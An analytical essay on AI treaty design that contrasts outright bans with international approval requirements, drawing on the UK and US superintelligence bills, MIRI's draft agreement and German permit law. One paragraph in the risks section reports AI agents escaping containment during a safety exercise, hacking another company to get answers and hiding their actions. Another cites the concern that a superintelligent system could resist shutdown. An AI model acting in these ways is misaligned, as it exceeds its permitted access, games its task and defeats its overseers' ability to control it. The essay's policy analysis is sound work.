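# Banning further advanced AI or requiring international approval for it: two kinds of treaty clause

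## The two clauses and the proposals behind them

International proposals to restrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use two kinds of treaty clause. A prohibition clause, also called a restriction clause, forbids an activity and gives no body routine power to permit it. An approval requirement, also called a consent requirement, forbids the activity unless a named international body approves it first. As of December 2026, no AI treaty with either clause is in force.

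Under a prohibition clause, a company in a member country cannot get permission to train a model larger than any before it. Its government has promised the other members that no one on its territory will train one, so the national regulator must refuse even if the company presents a good safety case. The company can lobby to amend the treaty or wait for whatever conditions the treaty sets for ending the ban, and it can build smaller models in the meantime.

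Under an approval requirement, the same company files an application, which its government would probably forward to the approving body. This is the council, agency or group of states whose decision makes the activity lawful. During the weeks or months of review, the company may not start the run, just as under a ban. Approval makes the run lawful, perhaps on conditions about security or testing. If the body refuses or does not answer, the run remains unlawful.

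### Parties, training runs and thresholds

A treaty binds the states that have consented to it, known as parties. Other states, known as non-parties, have no obligations under it. A treaty reaches companies only when a party writes its obligations into national law and enforces that law with its own regulators and courts.

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI and now before the British Parliament, shows what such a law might look like. It would make it a crime to develop a superintelligent system intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to order the model forfeited and, unless investigators need it as evidence, destroyed. A developer charged with intentional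 development could not plead good aims or compliance with a voluntary code. The bill would also bind the Crown, so the state could not develop such a system either.

Most of the rules depend on the training run, the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it does with an input). Drafters often want a limit that an inspector can check. One candidate is a FLOP threshold, a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training above which a rule applies. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version of an American bill on superintelligence generally covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, and a new cabinet secretary would adjust the figure every year. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in just under twelve days.

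Superintelligence is harder to define. The word generally means AI that far exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of their American bill, uses a lower threshold. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and also any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Standard describes the ban as covering AI that surpasses humans in most fields, which is a somewhat stricter test. ControlAI's draft covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police, and it makes no comparison with human intellect. A system might well meet one of these definitions but not another.

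Both clauses concern *further* advanced AI, and people could usually keep the systems they already have. The American bill would pause the training, modification and fine-tuning of covered systems and the deployment of unreleased ones. Released models could apparently keep running, but without further changes. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, likewise argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a ban would let other AI development for defence and competitiveness continue.

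His own organisation's draft would restrict work at lower levels of capability than that suggests. It would require developers to take precautions against material improvement in four "precursor skills", including cyberattack and the manipulation of people, and would make automated AI research a separate offence. AI companies increasingly use their current models to build the next ones, so that offence could cover work already under way.

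### The risks and the race

The case for either clause starts from the fear that developers will build AI they cannot control. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes this argument on security grounds in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He argues that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, would not be a mere instrument, because it could copy itself, improve itself and resist a shutdown, and that there is no foreseeable technical means of controlling it. He concludes that no state has an interest in anyone building such a system.

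Official bodies are more cautious. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026 that AI capabilities could, on the present course, advance faster than the ability to oversee them. The institute called itself "highly uncertain" about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It was firmer in saying that it saw no reliable evidence that current methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

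Nearly every advocate also cites an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The incident is good evidence that containment can fail with current systems but much weaker evidence about a system that could overpower a state, and the argument for a treaty depends on extrapolating from the first to the second.

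The other half of the case is competition between developers. A developer that believes in the danger may still continue, because stopping alone would give someone else the lead. Lord Hunt, a former British minister, writes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that each company feels compelled to speed up because its competitors are doing so. He recalls that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

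OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the company's complaint that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep comparable standards. States have the same worry about each other. Critics of the American bill warn that slowing down at home could weaken the country's competitiveness. Miotti replies that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, so a national ban needs an international policy beside it. Either clause would address the problem by stopping all parties at the same point, though states outside the treaty might not stop.

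### Calls for a ban

The best-known demand is a short statement from October 2025, published online by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely. This is a prohibition rather than an approval requirement, even though the ban could end, because they name no body that could grant permission case by case. The statement has at least 71,390 signatures. Miotti points to the political range of the signatories, from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

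In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill on 8 September 2026. The draft's purposes include "demonstrable progress towards an international agreement" that prohibits superintelligence and restricts its precursors, so the national ban is meant as a first step to a treaty. The bill is unlikely to pass. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back it, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government did not rule out narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

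Supporters sometimes quote a larger number. Before he introduced the bill, Sobel counted over 125 parliamentarians in a coalition behind ControlAI. But those members endorsed "binding regulations on the most powerful AI", which one can support without supporting a ban.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it later that month, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would ban any person or company from developing or deploying superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to pursue international agreements, and to use tools such as export controls, to stop anyone in the world from developing superintelligence. Both versions went to committee. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a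 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a national emergency, and that he plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027. He will then have a Senate majority behind him, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, but it is unknown how many of its members would vote for this bill.

### Calls for something like approval

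The second part of the same American bill covers advanced AI below the level of superintelligence. It would only pause development until a new federal department had staff, safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Development could then resume under review. This is close to an approval requirement, except that the reviewer would be a national agency. An approval requirement in a treaty would give an international body that decision, or at least a veto over it, and none of the prominent political proposals of late 2026 would do this.

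FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, also combines an approval requirement with a ban. In a statement during the UN General Assembly's opening week, he called for licensing regimes that would make companies guarantee safety before development and again before release (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). He also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. He addressed these demands to "every country", each acting for itself.

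OpenAI's position moved in this direction on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that a cap was already under active discussion at an industry conference in Berkeley at the start of October.

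OpenAI's proposal resembles an approval requirement, since developers may cross a threshold after showing safeguards, but it names no one to give the approval. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that OpenAI's post does not mention laws or intervention by the US government, and OpenAI presented its principles as shared industry standards. The current proposal would therefore leave developers to judge one another, or themselves. It also differs from Sanders's position because its rising limits would eventually permit superintelligence.

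### Calls for neither

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued since September for slowing AI development. In a second essay, published on the same day as OpenAI's post, he committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes the passage and writes that Amodei worries mainly about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry mainly about how much smarter than people it should get. Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

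Amodei does want legislation. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists these principles from his essay: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. Such requirements can slow a company down and reveal what it is doing, but a developer that meets them can proceed without anyone's consent. Miotti objects to the whole approach because he thinks developing superintelligence more slowly leads to the same outcome.

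Governments have so far proposed similar measures. Burnham hopes that the G20 will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that his government puts this ahead of any dedicated law at home. IBTimes UK lists the four safeguards he has in mind: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. None of them would ban a class of system or require developers to apply to an international body, although "human control" is broad enough that negotiators could later include a limit under it. The same is true of the declaration that AI must stay under human control, which 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted in September 2026.

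The US government is even further from accepting either clause. At the UN that week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. According to The Standard, his administration's Executive Order 14409 includes measures on national security risks but rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. An approval requirement that covered release would need such licensing.

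## What separates a ban from an approval requirement

The simplest prohibition clause reads "no one shall do X", and the simplest approval requirement reads "no one shall do X unless body B approves". The second is the first with an exception added, so an approval requirement is also a prohibition.

Let A be the set of projects that B has approved. Under an approval requirement, a project is lawful if and only if it belongs to A, which starts out empty and grows with each approval. Under a prohibition clause, A is always empty. The two clauses therefore both allow no projects until B approves one.

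Ordinary commercial law works the other way round. According to *Prohibition of business due to unreliability*, a municipal guide from Gutach, anyone in Germany may carry on a trade unless the authorities ban them as unreliable. An AI treaty on that model would let developers train whatever they liked until an international body objected.

The two clauses differ in four ways: the default (the legal position when the approving body decides nothing), who decides and by what vote, the test they apply, and whether a decision covers one project or the whole activity. Drafters can set each separately, so two approval requirements can differ more from each other than one of them does from a ban.

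### The default, the test and the scope of a decision

Under both clauses, a project is normally prohibited by default. Under a ban it stays prohibited if nobody acts, but once a body has approved a project under an approval requirement, the developer may carry on until someone withdraws the approval. Schreiber (2000), in *Das Regelungsmodell der Genehmigung im integrierten Umweltschutz*, a German dissertation on environmental permits, calls this the stabilising function of a permit, alongside its more obvious function of control. Lawmakers can weaken the effect with an expiry date, a power of revocation or a power to impose new conditions later. A company that had spent billions on an approved training run would want strong protection against revocation, while an approving body that had just learned of a new danger would want the company to have none.

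An approval requirement can amount to a ban if its test is impossible to meet. *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), decided by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, concerned a fast breeder reactor that needed a licence under the Atomic Energy Act. The authorities could grant one only if the operator took every precaution that current science and technology made necessary. An operator can meet that demanding standard, and the court refused to require more. It reasoned that a law requiring absolute certainty that no danger to fundamental rights could arise would rule out almost any state approval of technology. The court held that citizens have to bear the uncertainty that remains beyond the limits of "practical reason".

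Supporters of nuclear power often quote this passage. *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a flyer by the campaign group Nuklearia, quotes it under the heading that Germany may not arbitrarily ban nuclear energy. The quotation does little to support that claim, because the judges were explaining how strict a licensing law has to be, and a legislature might still have good reasons to allow no licences at all.

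The court's reasoning implies that an AI treaty allowing superintelligence only on proof of absolute safety would be a ban in the form of an approval requirement. Some parties might want that. The court could ask citizens to live with the leftover risk of a reactor, but advocates of a ban believe that the leftover risk of superintelligence is human extinction, and they could well insist on a test that nobody can currently pass. Unlike a plain ban, such a clause would still let the body approve a project without changing the treaty if safety methods improved enough for the developer to pass.

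The last difference is how much a single decision covers. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) quotes the October 2025 statement, whose signatories want a ban "not lifted before" their conditions on scientific consensus and public support are met. The ban would then presumably end for every developer at once. An approving body usually decides on one project, or on part of one. At Kalkar, the authorities issued a first partial construction permit in December 1972 and left later stages for later decisions. An AI body could likewise approve a training run without yet deciding on release.

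### Who decides, and by what vote

In *International law and advanced AI*, a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Baker (2024) mentions that either the other states in the treaty or a body the treaty creates could approve an advanced training run. In both cases, much depends on how many members vote and how many must agree.

Suppose each member approves a given application with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the body has *n* members and requires unanimity, the application passes with probability *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.9, this gives 0.9² = 0.81 with two members, 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 with five and 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21 with fifteen. For the other voting rules, the probability of passing is the sum of the probabilities of each number of yes votes that meets the threshold.

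| Members | Unanimity | Two-thirds majority | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 59% | 92% | 99% |
| 15 | 21% | 99.8% | 99.997% |

If fifteen members each have an independent 90% chance of approving an application, they will reject about four in five applications under unanimity and about one in 30,000 under a simple majority. For an application to have an even chance under unanimity, each member would need a more than 95% chance of approving it.

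But majority voting can also be strict. If each of the fifteen members approves with probability 0.4, a simple majority passes 21% of applications, which is the same share that a unanimity rule passes when each member approves with probability 0.9. The outcome depends on the typical member's opinion under a majority rule and on the most reluctant member's under unanimity.

The assumption that members vote independently leaves out several effects, some of which would make approval more likely and others less likely. Members would read the same safety report and hear the same experts, so their votes would tend to agree. If they always agreed, a unanimity rule would pass 90% of applications regardless of the number of members. Alliances have a similar effect. If fifteen members voted as three solid blocs, the result would be the same as for a council of three, and unanimity would pass 73%.

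Rivalry lowers the chance of approval. Suppose one of the fifteen members is a rival of the applicant's country and approves with a probability of only 0.1, while the other fourteen stay at 0.9. Unanimity then passes about 2% of applications. A council that included both the United States and China would probably have such a member for nearly every application that mattered. But the rival might trade its consent for access to the model or for approval of its own next project, in which case *p* would depend more on the bargain than on the evidence. The 21% figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast, of how quickly a unanimity rule brings an approval requirement close to a ban, even when nobody on the council wants one.

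### Preventive and repressive prohibitions

German administrative lawyers have long worked with this kind of rule, which they call a *Verbot mit Erlaubnisvorbehalt*, a prohibition subject to permission. Schreiber traces the doctrine to the jurists Otto Mayer and Richard Thoma. German lawyers distinguish two types. A preventive prohibition covers an activity that is acceptable in principle, and the authority checks beforehand that the applicant will carry it out properly. A repressive prohibition covers an activity that is unwanted in principle, and the authority permits it only in rare cases.

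Schreiber discusses two criteria for telling preventive prohibitions from repressive ones: the applicant's legal position and the social harmfulness of the activity. An applicant who meets the conditions has a right to the permit under a preventive prohibition, but under a repressive one the applicant can only ask the authority to use its discretion.

Two German examples show the contrast in legal position. The parliamentary research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025), explains that a citizen is entitled to a passport unless a ground for refusal in the passport law applies. By contrast, the arms export law that Greenpeace (2021) drafted would require exporters to have a permit but give no one a right to receive it.

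In German law, the type of prohibition depends on what the legislature regards as the normal outcome, so a preventive prohibition can cover a very dangerous activity that the state normally permits. Heidenheim's *Life situations*, a municipal guide, lists the trade in weapons, ammunition and explosives among the businesses that need a licence, along with restaurants and taxi firms. Applicants have to prove that they are reliable and often that they are skilled. The rules for itinerant traders include repressive prohibitions. Some of these traders' activities are unlawful in principle, according to FIM-Portal's *Reisegewerbe Bewilligung von Ausnahmen zu Verboten*, a government service description. The authority can make an exception in an individual case, but only on application, only for its own area and always for a limited time.

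Germany's past cannabis rules show what a repressive prohibition can mean for an applicant. In 2013 the drug was still in Annex I of the Narcotics Act, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2013) noted, and the authority could license drugs in that annex only as an exception, for science or another public interest. Asked whether scientists could study a controlled legal supply of cannabis, the Bundestag's research service said that every participant would need their own permit and that it expected considerable practical difficulties.

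A patient with multiple sclerosis eventually obtained permission to grow cannabis at home. He could not afford the legal alternatives, and his health insurer would not pay for them. The federal drug authority granted permission only after the Federal Administrative Court ordered it to in April 2016, more than five years after the first judgment in his case. DocCheck's *Medizinalhanf* reports that this was the first such permission the authority had given, and that it would last only until a planned law on medical cannabis took effect. Exemptions never came close to ending the ban. General legalisation took a further act of parliament, which removed cannabis from the Narcotics Act. The Branchenverband Cannabiswirtschaft, the industry's trade association, called that step a paradigm shift when it commented on the bill.

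An approval requirement in an AI treaty could be of either type. Baker writes that a regime for AI development would also have to provide for the continued safe development of systems above its threshold, because people expect large benefits from them. This is the preventive view. Des Browne's argument that no state has an interest in anyone building superintelligence leads to the repressive view. Two governments could sign the sentence "no training above the threshold without the council's approval" and disagree from the first application, because one expects the council to approve any competent project and the other expects it to approve almost none. Drafters can prevent this dispute by stating in the treaty whether a developer who passes the test has a right to approval.

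Such a right is weaker between states than within one. A trader who is refused approval in Germany can sue in the administrative courts, and the patient got his cannabis because judges could give orders to the drug authority. A state whose application is rejected by an international council has no comparable remedy unless the treaty gives a tribunal jurisdiction over the council's decisions.

German lawyers also doubt that anyone can draw the distinction cleanly. Schreiber observes that an authority's freedom to interpret a vague legal condition increasingly resembles open discretion. If the condition is "adequate safety", an applicant's right to a permit may offer little protection, since officials decide what is adequate. He also questions whether social harmfulness can serve as a criterion in a society whose members disagree about values and technological risk. He therefore keeps two types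 of prohibition but distinguishes them by whether the legislature lets the authority only check compliance or also shape the outcome. His version may suit an AI treaty better than the older one, because negotiators who disagree about whether superintelligence is desirable may still agree on how much freedom to give a council.

### Are a unanimous approval rule and a unanimous amendment rule the same?

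A sceptic can object that the distinction disappears when every party has a veto. Suppose fifteen states ban superintelligence in a treaty that they can amend only unanimously. Now suppose the same states instead require approval from a council that decides unanimously. In both cases, nobody may build superintelligence until all fifteen agree. The sceptic concludes that the two treaties differ in wording but give each state the same power.

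The objection is correct about the veto. It would be almost entirely correct if there were only one project anyone would ever want to carry out, because deciding on that project would then be the same as deciding on the activity.

With many projects, the two arrangements can give very different chances that at least one goes ahead. Suppose, in the voting example, that developers have twenty projects and that each state votes yes with probability 0.9, independently each time. Under the approval requirement, the council votes on each project separately, with a 21% chance of approval each time, and approves about four on average. Under the ban, the states vote once on whether to lift it, so there is a 21% chance that all twenty projects become lawful and a 79% chance that none does. The average is again about four, but the chance that at least one project goes ahead is 99% under the approval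 requirement and 21% under the ban.

If one bad project is enough to cause a catastrophe, these numbers favour the ban. They are not conclusive, because the council would have examined each project it approved, while the amendment would allow all twenty without examination. Assuming that votes on successive applications are independent also exaggerates the gap. A government that opposes superintelligence on principle will vote against all twenty applications, and if such governments are common, the approval requirement will work much like the ban.

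The fifteen states could also pass a narrow amendment that admits one project and leaves the ban otherwise in place, as a defender of the objection can point out. But for each project they would have to set up what an approving body has permanently: a way to apply, technical staff to examine the evidence, and a meeting at which delegates vote. Many treaties also require each state to ratify an amendment at home after its diplomats have agreed to it. If each state ratifies with probability 0.9, this second step lowers the chance of success for fifteen states from 21% to about 4%. Each state has the same formal veto under either clause, but the amendment procedure is much harder for the developer to use.

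The two arrangements also differ in whether a state must justify a refusal. A state can refuse to amend a treaty without giving a reason, but a council member voting on an application under a test in the treaty is in a weaker position to refuse for unrelated reasons. The International Court of Justice took this view of votes on new members of the United Nations in 1948, when it advised that a state may not make its consent depend on conditions that the UN Charter does not contain. The opinion had a modest practical effect, since the great powers went on blocking each other's candidates until they agreed a package deal in 1955. Members of an AI council with a clear test would probably behave similarly, although a member that blocked a sound application would have to defend its vote against a written standard.

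The objection also holds only if the council must approve applications unanimously. If the council decides by simple majority while amendments still need every party's consent, it approves nearly every application in the example, while the ban remains in place four times out of five. A state that wants a ban but must settle for an approval requirement should therefore care more about the voting rule than about the name of the clause.

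### Hard cases

A moratorium with an end date is a prohibition clause for as long as it lasts. On 18 March 2011, a week after the Fukushima disaster began, the environment ministry of the German state of Hesse ordered the company RWE to shut down Block A of its Biblis nuclear power station for three months, as Wieland (2014) recounts. The peculiarity of such an order is its default, which changes on a known day. If nobody has decided anything by then, the activity becomes lawful again. (Biblis A in fact never restarted, because the German parliament withdrew its authorisation that summer.)

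For the same reason, a unanimity rule that makes a permanent ban hard to lift makes a moratorium hard to extend. If all fifteen parties have to agree to an extension, and each independently agrees with probability 0.9, the moratorium has a 79% chance of lapsing. A government that wants to build superintelligence can block the extension and wait for the moratorium to end.

A ban with exemptions is harder to classify, because someone can still permit something. It remains a ban if the exemptions are narrow and the central activity stays unlawful, as when a treaty bans superintelligence but lets an agency approve small experiments on how to contain dangerous models. If the agency may exempt any project it considers to be in the public interest, it can permit what the parties meant to forbid, and the clause is then an approval requirement with a presumption against approval, even if its heading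 calls it a ban. The classification also depends on how often the agency grants exemptions. If it grants them every month, the ban has become a licensing scheme, which would not be true if the first exemption came only after five years of litigation.

Some approval rules count silence as consent. In German administrative procedure law this is called a *Genehmigungsfiktion*. Where a statute provides for it, an application counts as approved once the deadline has passed, normally after three months. Such a clause is still an approval requirement during the waiting period, since the developer may not start. After that it works like a right to object, and its effect depends on how many members must object to refuse an application. If one objection is enough, the outcome is the same as under unanimity, provided that every member reads every application in time, which small states with few experts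 may be unable to do. If refusal needs a majority of fifteen members and each objects independently with probability 0.1, the council will stop about one application in 30,000. If the council is deadlocked, every application goes through, whereas under an ordinary approval requirement they would all be blocked.

A duty only to notify is neither a ban nor an approval requirement. For example, IHK Frankfurt am Main's *Authorization*, a chamber of commerce list of regulated trades, says that businesses laying above-ground cables only have to report their work to the chamber of crafts. Schreiber treats notification as a separate regulatory model from the permit. Baker sees a use for it in an AI treaty. If developers' governments had to give notice before an advanced system was trained, other states could meet and discuss precautions. They could not forbid the training run, however. If the treaty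 added a waiting period and a power to object, the duty to notify would in effect become approval by silence.

Finally, a clause may bind states without obliging them to stop anyone else. "No party shall train a model above the threshold without the consent of the council" is an approval requirement for governments. A government could let a private company train the model and plausibly deny any breach. The clause would therefore miss most of the relevant activity, since Baker notes that companies design almost all of the most powerful models. He considers two remedies. The treaty can require states to impose the rule through domestic law, or it can place obligations on companies directly. The second approach is less common and would probably still leave enforcement to states.

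A ban can have the same loophole if it commits the parties only to refrain from building superintelligence themselves. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) closes it by also requiring each party to prohibit and prevent such development within its jurisdiction.

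## How the draft AI agreements use the two clauses

The most detailed draft treaty on advanced AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains both clauses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the risk of extinction from AI, published it in November 2025 as an example for governments to adapt. MIRI's researchers call their numbers best guesses, expect negotiators to split the contents across several treaties, and concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

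Article I commits each party not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines by its ability to destroy humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the rules applied in practice are in Article IV, which sorts runs by size.

### Three bands of training

A developer may train with up to 10²² operations without reporting to anyone. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval, and the parties ban any run above 10²⁴. For post-training, the further training of a model after its first large run, the ban starts lower, at 10²³.

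Sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Together they cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross the 10²² threshold by accident, but a large company would quickly reach 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3×10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. MIRI's researchers deliberately chose a threshold below the leading models because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

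The post-training rule deals with models that predate the agreement. Under Article II, any training of such a model counts as post-training. Developers have published many of these models for anyone to download. The drafters see no feasible way to stop people from using them, but think states can prevent large modifications.

Before a developer in the middle band can start training, its government must report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, and give the body supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China then visit the facility to check that the code uses only methods on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. Both countries must approve the run in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the half-trained model and order a pause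 if it sees worrying capabilities. An approval therefore gives a developer much less security than an ordinary permit would.

Article IV lists what inspectors should check but contains no test that would oblige them to approve. In the German terms of the previous section, the applicant legally faces a repressive prohibition, since a developer who does everything right still has no claim to permission. The drafters' notes, however, suggest that some runs are meant to be allowed. They describe models trained with around 10²² operations as innocuous so far. The drafters also want to monitor medium-sized runs, partly to learn how fast algorithms are improving, which requires some of these runs to go ahead.

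The two clauses also appear together outside Article IV. A party that wants to move AI chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval. MIRI's *Summary* explains that the technical body would review some sensitive research and the parties would prohibit the rest.

### A council of two

An Executive Council sits above the technical body and at first has two members, the United States and China. It decides by consensus, so nothing changes if the two disagree. Each can also veto any decision of the technical body. The council may admit more members or invite other parties to join its debates without a vote. The drafters argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and that a treaty is easier to adapt when few states have to agree.

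How hard it is to get approval from the two inspectors depends on where the applicant is. An American company can usually count on its own government, so it mainly needs to persuade China. A French company has to persuade both, because France has no vote. In the earlier voting example, a council of two passed 81% of applications. If one of the two approved only one application in ten, the council would pass 9%.

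The council can also move the line between the two clauses. Article IV lets the technical body change the training thresholds, subject to the council members' vetoes. If it raised the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, every run in between could be approved instead of being banned, without an amendment to the treaty. More fundamental changes do need an amendment, but according to MIRI the council adopts these by consensus too. Washington and Beijing could therefore lift the ban together, and either could keep it in place. In this draft, a ban differs little from an approval requirement because the same states hold a veto over both.

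The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and any one member can block approval. Suppose a new algorithm makes runs of 10²³ operations dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the ban line to that figure on 1 March. If the council does not approve the change, the earlier, higher threshold returns, which favours the developer. A government on the council that wants the larger runs allowed again only has to withhold its consent until the end of the month.

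### Five imaginary runs

Five examples show how Article IV sorts projects:

- A university trains a new model with 5×10²¹ operations. The run is free, and the university does not have to report it.
- A company trains a new model with 5×10²³ operations. It may not start until both inspectors have approved in writing.
- A company trains a general-purpose model with 3×10²⁴ operations, about as many as DeepSeek-V3 took. The agreement bans this run.
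- A company takes a model that predates the agreement and trains it further with 2×10²³ operations. The agreement bans this too, although a new model of the same size would only need approval.
- A laboratory wants to train a medical model with 2×10²⁴ operations. The ban applies unless the technical body grants a carve-out.

The last case depends on paragraph 4 of Article IV, which allows the technical body to authorise carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including some runs above the ban line. Either council member can veto the authorisation. Because the run is also larger than 10²², the article, read literally, seems to require the two inspectors' written approval as well, which would give each government two chances to stop the laboratory.

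Whether the top band is still a ban depends on how broad these carve-outs are. The last item on the list is other activities that the Director-General deems safe, which could in principle include a general-purpose model. Another paragraph requires a party that discovers a run above the thresholds to halt it, but lets the run resume if the technical body approves, and doesn't exclude runs above the ban line. The two vetoes would probably keep both provisions narrow. The top band works as a prohibition clause for general-purpose models, but is closer to an approval requirement with a presumption against approval for medical and other specialised models.

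The fourth case shows a gap in the paragraph on carve-outs, which mentions training runs above 10²⁴ operations but not post-training above 10²³. A hospital that wanted to adapt an existing model with 2×10²³ operations might therefore have no way to get an exemption, while the laboratory could get one for a new model that takes ten times as many. This looks like an oversight that negotiators could fix by adding a sentence.

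A second gap, which would be harder to close, is that Article IV does not say whether successive runs on the same model count together. A developer could post-train a model ten times, using 9×10²² operations each time, and reach nine times the limit. Each round would need approval, so the approval requirement protects the ban by letting inspectors notice and refuse. But in the lowest band, a developer could reach the same total with a hundred rounds of 9×10²¹ operations without reporting any of them.

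### The compute cap of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023) proposed the 10²⁴ figure before MIRI's draft did, as the "Moratorium Threshold" in a treaty that Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil. Its ban goes further than MIRI's because it covers the deployment, possession and use of systems above the threshold as well as their development. Read literally, it would have forced the parties to withdraw GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2023 and which took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

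A second band starts at 10²¹ operations and runs up to the threshold for the ban. Developers in this band must show that they follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards", and the draft gives security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits as examples. Each state writes and applies these rules itself. It could require a licence or only a completed form, and other governments would have no say in either case. The company with the run of 5×10²³ operations would deal only with its national regulator. The treaty therefore has a prohibition clause but no requirement for international approval.

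A separate paragraph bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much computation they take. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. They would also promise to negotiate in good faith over an international agency, which would take over adjusting the thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium given compelling evidence that superintelligence can be built and deployed safely.

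The draft gives the agency power over the compute threshold but not over the separate ban on superintelligence. If the agency found that superintelligence was safe to build and lifted the threshold for that reason, the parties would still be bound not to build it unless they amended the treaty. The agency also does not exist when the treaty takes effect, and if the negotiations over it failed, nobody would have the power to lift either restriction.

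### A pause that depends on audits

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals of the previous two years and added their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under this treaty, crossing a compute threshold triggers a set of audits whose findings determine whether development must pause, so nothing is banned in advance.

AI safety institutes, which are government bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute, would make the decisions. They would also set the threshold above which models are checked, but the proposal gives no number for it. An institute or another public body would examine the inner workings of each such model at intervals during development, and accredited private firms could audit the company's security and management. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must make sure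 that its development pauses.

The proposal leaves unclear whether training stops or continues by default, because it puts the burden of proof on both the developers and the institutes. Developers are supposed to convince the institutes that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they have to pause only if the institutes determine that it does. If tests on a half-trained model are inconclusive, the developer has not convinced the institutes, which suggests that training should stop, but the institutes have not determined that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that training may continue.

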